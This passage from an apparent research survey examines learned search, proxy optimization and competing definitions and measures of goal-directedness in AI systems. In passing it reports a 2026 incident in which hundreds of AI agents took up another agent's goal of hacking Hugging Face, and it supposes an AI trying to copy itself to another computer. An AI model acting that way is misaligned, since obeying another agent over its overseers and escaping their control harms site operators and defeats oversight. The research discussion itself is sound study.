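The best evidence of learned search comes from games. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error. The network stores its future moves as activity at locations on the board, and extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Negative activity can spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path emerge. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Sokoban agent that seems to form a naive plan, evaluate it, and change it if it won't work.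 This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by search.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but researchers have also studied the network alone. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play.

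Finding such an algorithm isn't enough to predict what the network will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move appeared at an intermediate layer but the network finally chose another. Its look-ahead was working normally, but later layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

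Papers on language models often test for "planning", which is a weaker property than search. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires the model to have an internal feature that encodes a later token and influences whether the model produces it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also requires the model to work backwards from that token to the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded at simple tasks like this. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models, the smallest with a billion parameters, but it used different tasks, including rhyming.

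*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information that researchers can detect in a model from information that the model uses. Using information doesn't have to involve search. A model can write "an" because it already represents "accountant" as a later word, without having compared it with "bookkeeper". These experiments therefore don't change the "unknown" in the table.

### Does more optimization make a flawed proxy worse?

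Alignment researchers often warn that optimizing harder makes the flaws in a proxy worse. This can be true if "harder" means concentrating probability on the outcomes that score highest on the proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind, in which an optimizer is a function that takes a starting distribution, a score for each state and a power k, and returns a new distribution. When k is zero, the distribution doesn't change. As k increases, the expected score never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability goes to states with scores near the maximum. The tilted sampling in the last section is an example, with k = 1/τ. Search isn't part of the definition, and we can't apply it to a ball in a bowl without first deciding what k would be.

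In their example, an AI controls two railway switches, and it has the same values as the humans except that it loves crashes. If all four states are equally likely at the start, we can also calculate Yudkowsky's bits from the AI's ranking:

| State | Value to humans | Value to the AI | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
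| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

The first bit raises the value to humans from 0.4 to 0.9, and the second causes a crash. With tilted sampling, the expected value to humans falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10 and to less than 0.01 at k = 50.

Cross and colleagues prove that if humans regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value in the AI's proxy can be enough to cause a disaster. The proxy only has to give the worst state the top score of 1. With twenty switches there are about a million states, so the AI could be right about all but one of them and still cause a disaster. If humans do regard some states as perfect, the proxy must also underrate each of those, because otherwise the AI might settle for one of them. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

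The warning doesn't apply if the proxy's errors are small everywhere. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), if the proxy never differs from the true value by more than ε for any available policy, maximizing it loses at most 2ε. In the worst case, the proxy overrates the AI's choice by ε and underrates the best policy by ε. An ε of 0.05 limits the loss to 0.1, but in the railway example the error about the crash is 1.0, so the guarantee is useless. Testing a proxy on ordinary cases can't establish such a bound, because the AI may choose a policy that nobody tested.

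The warning also fails if "more optimization" means more robustness, as it could on Flint's account. A thermostat that reads one degree too high keeps the room at 19 degrees when it is set to 20. With a stronger heater, it could do this on colder nights too, but the error would still be one degree. The error might be harder to correct, though, because if someone lit a small fire to supply the missing degree, the thermostat would turn down the heating and cancel out the fire's warmth.

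Flint's sense of "optimization" therefore fits a different worry, that an AI will undo people's attempts to correct it. But a system can optimize in this sense without resisting being switched off. The square-root program, for example, recovers when someone changes its guess but not when someone unplugs the computer.

The search definition supports the claim that a network could skilfully pursue an objective its designers never chose. Measuring optimization in bits doesn't support this claim on its own, since even a bottle cap has some bits of optimization. But a system that meets the search definition may search only a narrow range of options. A program that used a terrible scoring rule to choose among ten harmless plans would count as an optimizer but do no harm.

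Demski thinks a controller could be severely misaligned even if it does no internal search, though it wouldn't be deliberately planning to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

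## What does it mean for a system to be goal-directed?

Goal-directedness is the disputed property of acting for a goal. Alignment researchers care about it because the usual arguments that AIs will gather resources and avoid being switched off assume that AIs have goals. Some define it by a system's behaviour and others by its internal mechanism. For example, a heat-seeking missile seems to have the goal of hitting an aircraft, whether or not it searches through possible plans.

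### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we don't need to look inside an alarm clock to predict that it will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and expect it to act on its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior well from the intentional stance.

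*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Someone who thinks a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are more useful. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "it keeps the room near the set temperature" is about as simple as "it starts the heating when the room is too cold". The third example, a game-playing computer, is represented by the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

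*Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents, since even when an agent books the wrong flight, its operator will ask what it was trying to do. It describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. But the paper still calls for precise definitions of "goal" and "belief".

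People easily take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which explains a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a program that mostly picked out keywords and rephrased what they had typed. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines a robot that only follows a rule to find anything that looks blue and shoot it with a laser. If we say it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world, we have to explain why it keeps shooting at a blue hologram. We could add an exception for holograms, but the essay compares this to overfitting a curve.

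### Must a coherent agent have goals?

Some researchers had a more abstract reason to expect advanced AI to have goals. Suppose someone prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries, and apples to bananas, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one they prefer. If they start with an apple, they will pay a trader to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. They end up with an apple again, but three pennies poorer.

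This is a simple *coherence argument*. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as not going round in circles, they fit a utility function whose expected value the agent maximizes. The argument about AI goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences fit no utility function is liable to make choices that leave it worse off than it needed to be, by its own standards.
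2. A very capable AI would avoid such mistakes, or at least any that we could notice.
3. So we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers pursue goals, and more resources help with most goals.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the fourth step because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, if we assign one unit of utility to each twitch, a robot that only twitches and has enough battery for ten twitches scores 10, the most it can.

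That function doesn't quite work, as a commenter on Shah's essay pointed out for constructions of this kind. The robot could have plugged itself in and then twitched a hundred times, so it isn't really maximizing its twitches. A capable robot that did want as many twitches as possible might be dangerous, because it would have a reason to secure its power supply. But we can choose a different function:

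U = the number of twitches before the robot first does anything else

U is 10 if the robot twitches until its battery runs out, 5 if it waits until the sixth step to plug itself in, and 0 if it plugs itself in at the first step. The robot therefore maximizes U without caring about its power supply or anything else.

The same trick works for every system, since we can always assign utility to whatever its program makes it do. It even works for the person with the fruit, if the utility function ranks whole histories and puts the one with three pointless swaps at the top. So if all we know about an AI is that it maximizes some utility function, we can't predict anything about its behaviour. Shah did think people would probably build goal-directed AI, but that is a prediction about people and doesn't follow from the theorem.

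### Which utility functions count as goals?

We can make the claim informative by counting only simple utility functions as goals. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez compares two programs that predict the twitching robot's behavior. A program that just prints "it twitches again" is shorter than one that contains a utility function and works out which action would score highest. If we call a system goal-directed only when a utility function explains its behavior better, the twitching robot doesn't qualify, but AlphaGo does. Researchers would still have to agree on how to measure simplicity.

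Another restriction allows only goals about the state of the world, not about actions or histories. If all that matters is which fruit and how much money someone ends up with, the person who paid three pennies to get an apple back has clearly made a mistake, unless they prefer having less money.

This restriction excludes some things that people care about, such as winning a game without cheating, which depends on how the final state came about. It also allows a function that gives every state the same score, which any behaviour would maximize. One proposal avoids this by requiring the system's choices to affect its expected utility. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought that we can learn something about real systems from coherence arguments only once we limit preferences to those that people find relevant. He preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which makes this human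 judgement explicit.

One defense of coherence arguments, from a reviewer of Shah's essay, is that the original claim was conditional: if an AI has goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. That seems correct, but it leaves open whether the AI will have goals.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that conflicting preferences create pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, without claiming that such behaviour is logically necessary. A system with conflicting preferences has a reason to sort them out, as the person with the fruit would after noticing the missing pennies. This pressure acts on the preferences the system actually has, so an observer can't remove it by inventing other preferences that would make the behaviour look coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts both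 Shah's logical point and the possibility of such pressure.

Yudkowsky answers that developers reward AIs for results, so training will tend to eliminate an AI that goes round in circles, even one that values going round in circles for its own sake. He thinks AIs with such preferences would have been too incoherent to carry out the Hugging Face attack. Another commenter found this reasonable but noted that it adds the premise that the AI cares about outcomes. The commenter imagined teenagers in a stock market game who want the prices to show funny numbers and don't care about the fake money. They would pass up easy profits without failing at anything they wanted. Someone else replied that such players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to more coherent traders.

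*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the first step of the argument, claiming that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose strategies worse than an available alternative. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes agents who meet its conditions, but doesn't show that other agents will lose anything.

The argument from training seems the strongest of these answers. But it depends on how developers currently train AIs, so it could weaken if they changed their methods.

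### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's path through a small grid. A *device* follows a rule that links what it perceives to what it does. An *agent* has a goal and usually, but not always, takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

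P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

Here P(path | agent) is an average over all the goals the observer considers, and P(path | device) is an average over all the rules.

The experiments used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal, while a device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it. A system that ran in circles was classified as a device. One that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, at odds of about 940 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds that it was an agent were about 98,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. A system that turned towards a different balloon halfway was classified as an agent only when the calculation allowed goals to change.

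Whether an observer classifies a system as an agent or a device depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. For example, if the observer's list of goals doesn't include reaching an empty corner, no goal on it will fit a system that heads for one. The classification also depends on how the observer measures complexity. If only description length matters, the agent explanation can never be shorter than the device explanation by more than the length of a planning program, because a device's rule can consist of that program plus a goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest that an observer could also count running time.

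They accept that the result is subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that any measure of goal-directedness is objective. Behavioural measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and mechanistic ones depend on assumptions about what the system's internal states mean.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

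Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the comparison of agents and devices considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, so the comparison might classify it as an agent. But the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

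Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these figures swap. A mouse that goes right in order to get cheese should now go left, while one that turns right out of habit will still go right. The same should happen if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips. The mouse has to know about the change, for example by learning from repeated trials, so a single unannounced change wouldn't distinguish the two.

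Oddly, a thermostat isn't an agent by this test, but the thermostat and its design process together are. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues generally count the process that trains an AI as an agent, but not the trained policy, which no longer changes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is whether we can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs that guide its actions, regardless of how the system was made.

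The verdict on trained policies is less clear for language models. If a model is told in its prompt that two buttons have been swapped, it may press the other one without retraining. It would then seem to pass the test, as a person would.

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer for each suspected goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, for causal models.

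### What happens inside the system

Ngo's 2020 account is mechanistic. He thought the intentional stance works for people and familiar machines because we know roughly what goals they are likely to have. He thought we lack this knowledge for a huge neural network. He also distinguished a system's goals from the objectives its designers or evolution selected it to achieve. For example, an insect can help to maintain a complex society without understanding what it is doing.

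He found Hubinger and colleagues' search definition promising but saw two problems with it. It is unclear what, if anything, a human brain "explicitly represents", and the definition doesn't distinguish gradient descent from a planner such as a human. He instead proposed six traits that systems can have to varying degrees.

| Trait | What the system does | What might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that doesn't represent itself |
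| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer that only considers ways to divide up the question |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by their outcomes | A person following a moral rule regardless of the results |
| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | An AI that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A group whose members want different things |
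| Flexibility | Changes its plans when circumstances change | An AI that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

"Coherence" here means internal unity, which is different from having preferences that fit a utility function. The twitching robot's preferences fit a utility function, but the robot has no plan that could be unified.

In Ngo's account, goals can refer to any concept the system has, including moral rules and its own thoughts, so they don't have to be utility functions over states of the world. This makes the account hard to apply, because someone first has to find out which concepts a network has. Kenton and colleagues note that Ngo's traits leave room for interpretation and describe a much stronger kind of agent than their own account does.

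The main reason to examine a system's internals is that good behaviour can be misleading about its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with harmful objectives may still be helpful because helpfulness serves those objectives. Under a behavioural definition, we could then attribute the wrong goal to the system until its circumstances changed.

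In a 2021 literature review, Adam Shimi and colleagues extracted five tests for a definition of goal-directedness:

- It should not count every utility function as a goal.
- As goal-directedness increases, explaining a system by its goals should predict its behaviour better than a mechanical explanation does.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better to new circumstances.
- They should take account of effects further in the future.
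- They should pursue their goals more efficiently, but need only a minimal ability to achieve them.

The intentional stance did fairly well on these tests but was too informal. Shimi and colleagues preferred two more precise proposals, Fernandez's utility-based version of the stance and a definition by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Under Kosoy's definition, a system is more goal-directed if it takes a longer program to match its performance at some goal, after subtracting the length of the goal's description. Suppose a goal takes 200 bits to describe, and the shortest program that does at least as well as the system takes 1,000. If we ignore the bits needed for the system's beliefs, it has 800 bits of goal-directed intelligence. The twitching robot has almost none under the utility function we invented for it, because a program that twitches is about as short as a description of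 twitching.

These tests summarize what people have meant by the term, but some critics would rather define it as whatever property the arguments about AI risk depend on. The test about distant effects comes almost entirely from alignment research. Psychologists, for example, can call an animal's behaviour goal-directed even if the animal wants only the food in front of it.

### Trying and succeeding

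AlphaGo consistently loses to its stronger successor AlphaZero, although it plays in the same way as it does against opponents it beats. The natural conclusion is that AlphaGo still has the goal of winning but can't reach it. If a system had a goal only when we could predict that it would achieve that goal, AlphaGo would have the goal of winning against weaker opponents but not against AlphaZero.

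Shimi proposed measuring a system's "focus" on a goal separately from its success. We train many AIs on the goal, using different amounts of computing power. The closer the system's behaviour is to that of any one of these AIs, the higher its focus. A system that plays a game badly can therefore have high focus if it plays like an AI with little training. Shah objected that this could penalize reasonable ignorance. A person who wants sweet food may try an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. If all the trained AIs have already tried that fruit, they will avoid it, so the person will seem less focused on sweetness.

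The accounts also disagree about three simple cases: a metal-strip thermostat, an imaginary table that lists a perfect move for every chess position, and a terrible human chess player who is trying to win. Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions.

| Account | Thermostat | Perfect chess table | Terrible player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes some utility function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
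| Intentional stance | Barely | Yes | Yes, but with mistaken beliefs |
| Agent or device | Borderline | Agent | Agent, if the moves are good often enough |
| Causal test | Only with its designers | Only with its makers | Yes |
| Ngo's six traits | No | No | Yes, to some degree |

The chess table shows the difference between behaviour and mechanism most clearly. It never loses a game that it could have drawn or won, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour very well. But it doesn't compare moves or represent winning. If we changed the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins, the table would keep giving the old moves. It seems to fit what the wiki entry *goal directedness* calls *implicit* goal-directedness, where a system has no internal representation of a goal but still steers the world towards certain states.

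A bigger table could include moves for the new rules and an input specifying which rules apply. It would then seem to pass the causal test for that change, and we could add entries for any other change someone might try. Ngo would still not count it as goal-directed, because it would only be looking up answers.

The terrible player is the opposite case from the chess table. If we announced that the checkmated player would now win, the terrible player would start trying to get checkmated, perhaps just as badly, and so would pass the causal test. We can also recognize the goal by comparing agents and devices, if the player does better than chance. In a position with thirty legal moves and one best move, someone moving at random would find the best move about 3% of the time, so a player who finds it 20% of the time probably isn't moving at random. But if the player is so bad that the moves look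 random, we can't discover the goal by watching the games. An AI that was trying to copy itself to another computer but had no idea how might look harmless for the same reason, and then start to succeed once it learned more about computers.

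## Do measurements of goal-directedness agree with one another?

Researchers have turned some of the definitions in the last section into numerical measures, which can disagree. In simple cases, a system can get the highest possible score on one measure and the lowest on another. The few experiments that compare measures have had mixed results.

### Predicting a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's intentional stance into a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which an observer calculates as follows:

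1. Choose a candidate utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every level of expected utility that a system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent everything from clumsy to perfect pursuit of the goal, and assume as little else as possible.
3. Find the policy among these that best predicts what the system actually does.
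4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is a decision, s is what the system observes before making it, n is the number of options, and π′(d | s) is the probability that a predicting policy π′ assigns to d given s. The sum covers all the system's decisions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over the predicting policies from step 2. The logarithms are natural.

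For a single decision, these policies choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). This is the tilted sampling described earlier, with β = 1/τ and all actions equally likely before tilting. When β is zero, all actions remain equally likely.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = 0.69. It gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, since exp(0.69) is about 2 and exp(−0.69) is about 0.5. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing has an accuracy of log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

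MacDermott and colleagues proved several properties of the score:

- It doesn't change if someone multiplies all the utilities by a number other than zero or adds a constant to them.
- It is never negative. It is zero for random behaviour and reaches its maximum if the system follows the only optimal policy.
- It is zero if the system cannot affect the utility.
- If a system can affect a distant target only through some earlier state of the world, it scores at least as high for some goal about the earlier state as for any goal about the target. An agent with plans for next week that depend entirely on tomorrow will therefore look goal-directed about tomorrow too.

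A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows multiplying by −1. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this could give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

One experiment tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach the far corner without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When 10% of the agent's moves were random, it scored 2.4 for goal-directedness towards the game's real reward, and when 50% were random, it scored 0.2. The scores were 26.1 and 2.9 when a computer searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent. The real reward probably did badly because the policies used for prediction avoid mistakes that lose a lot of reward more than those that lose a little, whereas a random move can easily take the agent over the cliff.

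In another experiment, the agent always played optimally, but the goal grew from one square to four. Its goal-directedness score for the real reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain the general fall by saying that success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is trying. Searching for the best utility function gave scores between 32 and 36 throughout, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted this behaviour better than the real reward did.

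The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of goal. Any system that never acts randomly, such as the twitching robot in the last section, gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. Considering only goals about the system's effects avoids this problem. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text.

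### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system may fail because it can't do a task or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

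GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The models worked in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%, so averaging several readings would give a better estimate of the block's height.

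Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by giving it the separate task of finding the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made the same measurement errors as the model but always chose the blocks it estimated to be tallest. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulated builder's towers averaged 17 cm and the model's averaged 16.5 cm, the model would score (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

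In a second task, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In a third task, they also had to build the towers, while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined all of this with measuring the heights. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

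Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but it was no better than the other models at the third task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but didn't bring it up to its full ability.

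The models may have lacked the persistence the task required, or they may have been pursuing a different goal. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage them from measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so we can learn little about current agents from their scores.

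### Judging a model by its own map

A model can also fail because it has a false picture of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to account for this by examining the model's internal representations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

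Objects that looked like goals did affect the model's behavior. The model succeeded in every run where it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

The researchers then reconstructed the model's picture of the maze using *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The best kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but was vague about the walls. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% were optimal in the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor picture of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

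That is plausible, but the figure may be too high, because an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look optimal by chance. This is especially likely in an open maze, where two of the four possible moves are often optimal. Overall, the reconstructed maps accounted for the model's moves slightly less well than the real mazes did, with 83% of moves optimal on the reconstructed maps and 87% in the real mazes. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes read. When the researchers altered its internal activity to move the goal or the model's own position, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

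### Probes for goal-directedness itself

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness. They used two methods to produce policies. The first picks a policy at random, and the second generates a random reward and finds a policy that is good at earning it. They score a policy's goal-directedness by how many times more likely the second method is to produce it than the first. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds gives a policy a probability p of coming from the second method, the policy's score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

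They also compared policies for rewards spread over the whole environment with policies for "sparse" rewards, which depend on only a few states. Sparse rewards are simpler to describe, and an agent may have to plan further ahead to earn them.

Language models don't come with a list of states, so Xu and Rivera used an analogy. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token of the answer and others feedback on only one random token. They then trained a probe to tell these copies apart by their internal activity, and tested it on copies trained on a different set of problems. The probe correctly rated the copies with one-token feedback as the most sparsely trained, followed by those with ten-token feedback and then those with full feedback.

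The experiment shows that a probe can detect how much feedback a model got, but not that what the probe detects has anything to do with goals. A model that got feedback on one token per answer may have no more of a goal than one that got feedback on every token.

### The case against an objective measure

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that all such measures depend on choices made by the observer. They imagine MacDermott's mouse in a maze with no cheese. Wandering at random then works as well as any other way of getting cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't.

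MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that every mouse in this maze scores zero, so their measure doesn't mistake wandering for the pursuit of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all the mice are equally goal-directed. The measure detects a goal only if the system can affect whether the goal is achieved, so the objection seems right that a mouse searching frantically for cheese gets the same zero as one with no interest in it.

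Another objection is that a goal can be described more or less finely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add a further condition to a goal, such as being able to eat the cheese today, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. In a small example from CliffWorld, the optimal agent with the four-square goal scored 18.9 for the real reward and 35.4 for the goal that the computer found.

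Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the maze. If the mice compete, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and one may even walk away from the cheese as a bluff. MacDermott's method models one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. Game theory can handle two agents, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could treat the second mouse as part of the environment, but the score would then depend on the assumption that it never changes its strategy in response to the first.

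Probes avoid some of these problems but have others. A probe learns from examples that someone has labelled, so its results depend on that person's view of what a goal is. Xu and Rivera's probe, for instance, depends on the assumption that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness. Different networks may also pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned.

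They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, which goes further than the experiment supports. Their classifiers used the raw weights of very simple networks, whereas Xu and Rivera's probe used the activity of a language model while it ran.

### Measuring relative to a stated goal

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) answers that a measure like MacDermott's makes the observer's interpretation explicit, because it scores a system relative to a candidate goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that anyone measuring a system's agency must first choose a frame: where the system ends and its environment begins, which causes to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Speed also depends on the frame, since a passenger can be still relative to the train and moving relative to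 the track.

This reply partly meets the objection about granularity. Once we have also fixed the variables, "How well does wanting any cheese predict the mouse's behaviour?" has a single answer, unlike "How goal-directed is the mouse?" The reply also makes the score of zero in the empty maze less puzzling, because the score describes the evidence this maze can provide about the mouse's goal. It doesn't help with the two mice, where the difficulty is modelling and calculation. Nor does it justify the labels on a probe's training examples, although stating the labels would let others criticize them.

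Clark accepts that we also can't tell from this reply which goal is the system's own. Two goals can fit a system's behaviour equally well now but lead to different predictions later. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what anyone can predict about an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

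Part of this dispute looks verbal. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures in suitable settings if people state their assumptions, and Clark could agree with that. If both sides stopped using the word "objective", they would still disagree, mostly about whether these measures will be useful outside toy examples. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that they will, and would rather watch how groups of agents behave in realistic simulations.

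### Scoring the same system twice

A system that scores high on one measure doesn't have to score high on another. The table applies two of the measures to three mice, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side. For MacDermott's measure, the observer records where the cheese really is.

| Mouse | MacDermott's measure (maximum 0.69) | Everitt's measure (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always smells where the cheese is, and goes there 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.8 |
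| Smells the right side 80% of the time, and always goes where it smells cheese | 0.19 | 1 |
| Always smells where the cheese is, and always runs away from it | 0.69 | −1 |

The two measures rank the first two mice in opposite orders because MacDermott's penalizes the second mouse for its poor sense of smell and Everitt's doesn't. If the observer recorded what each mouse smelled instead of where the cheese was, the second mouse would score 0.69 on MacDermott's measure, and the measures would agree on the order of these two mice. The third mouse gets the best score on one measure and the worst on the other, but the minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest would remove that conflict.

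Other conflicts are harder to remove. The agents in the second CliffWorld experiment all played optimally, so they would all score 1 on Everitt's measure, yet their scores for the real reward ranged from 16.8 to 37.8. Another conflict involves the mouse from the last section that turns right out of habit. If the cheese is usually on the right and the mouse can't smell it, turning right is the best policy available, so the mouse gets full marks on both measures. But it would keep turning right if someone moved the cheese, so it fails the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that rescoring a system after changing its environment might fix this.

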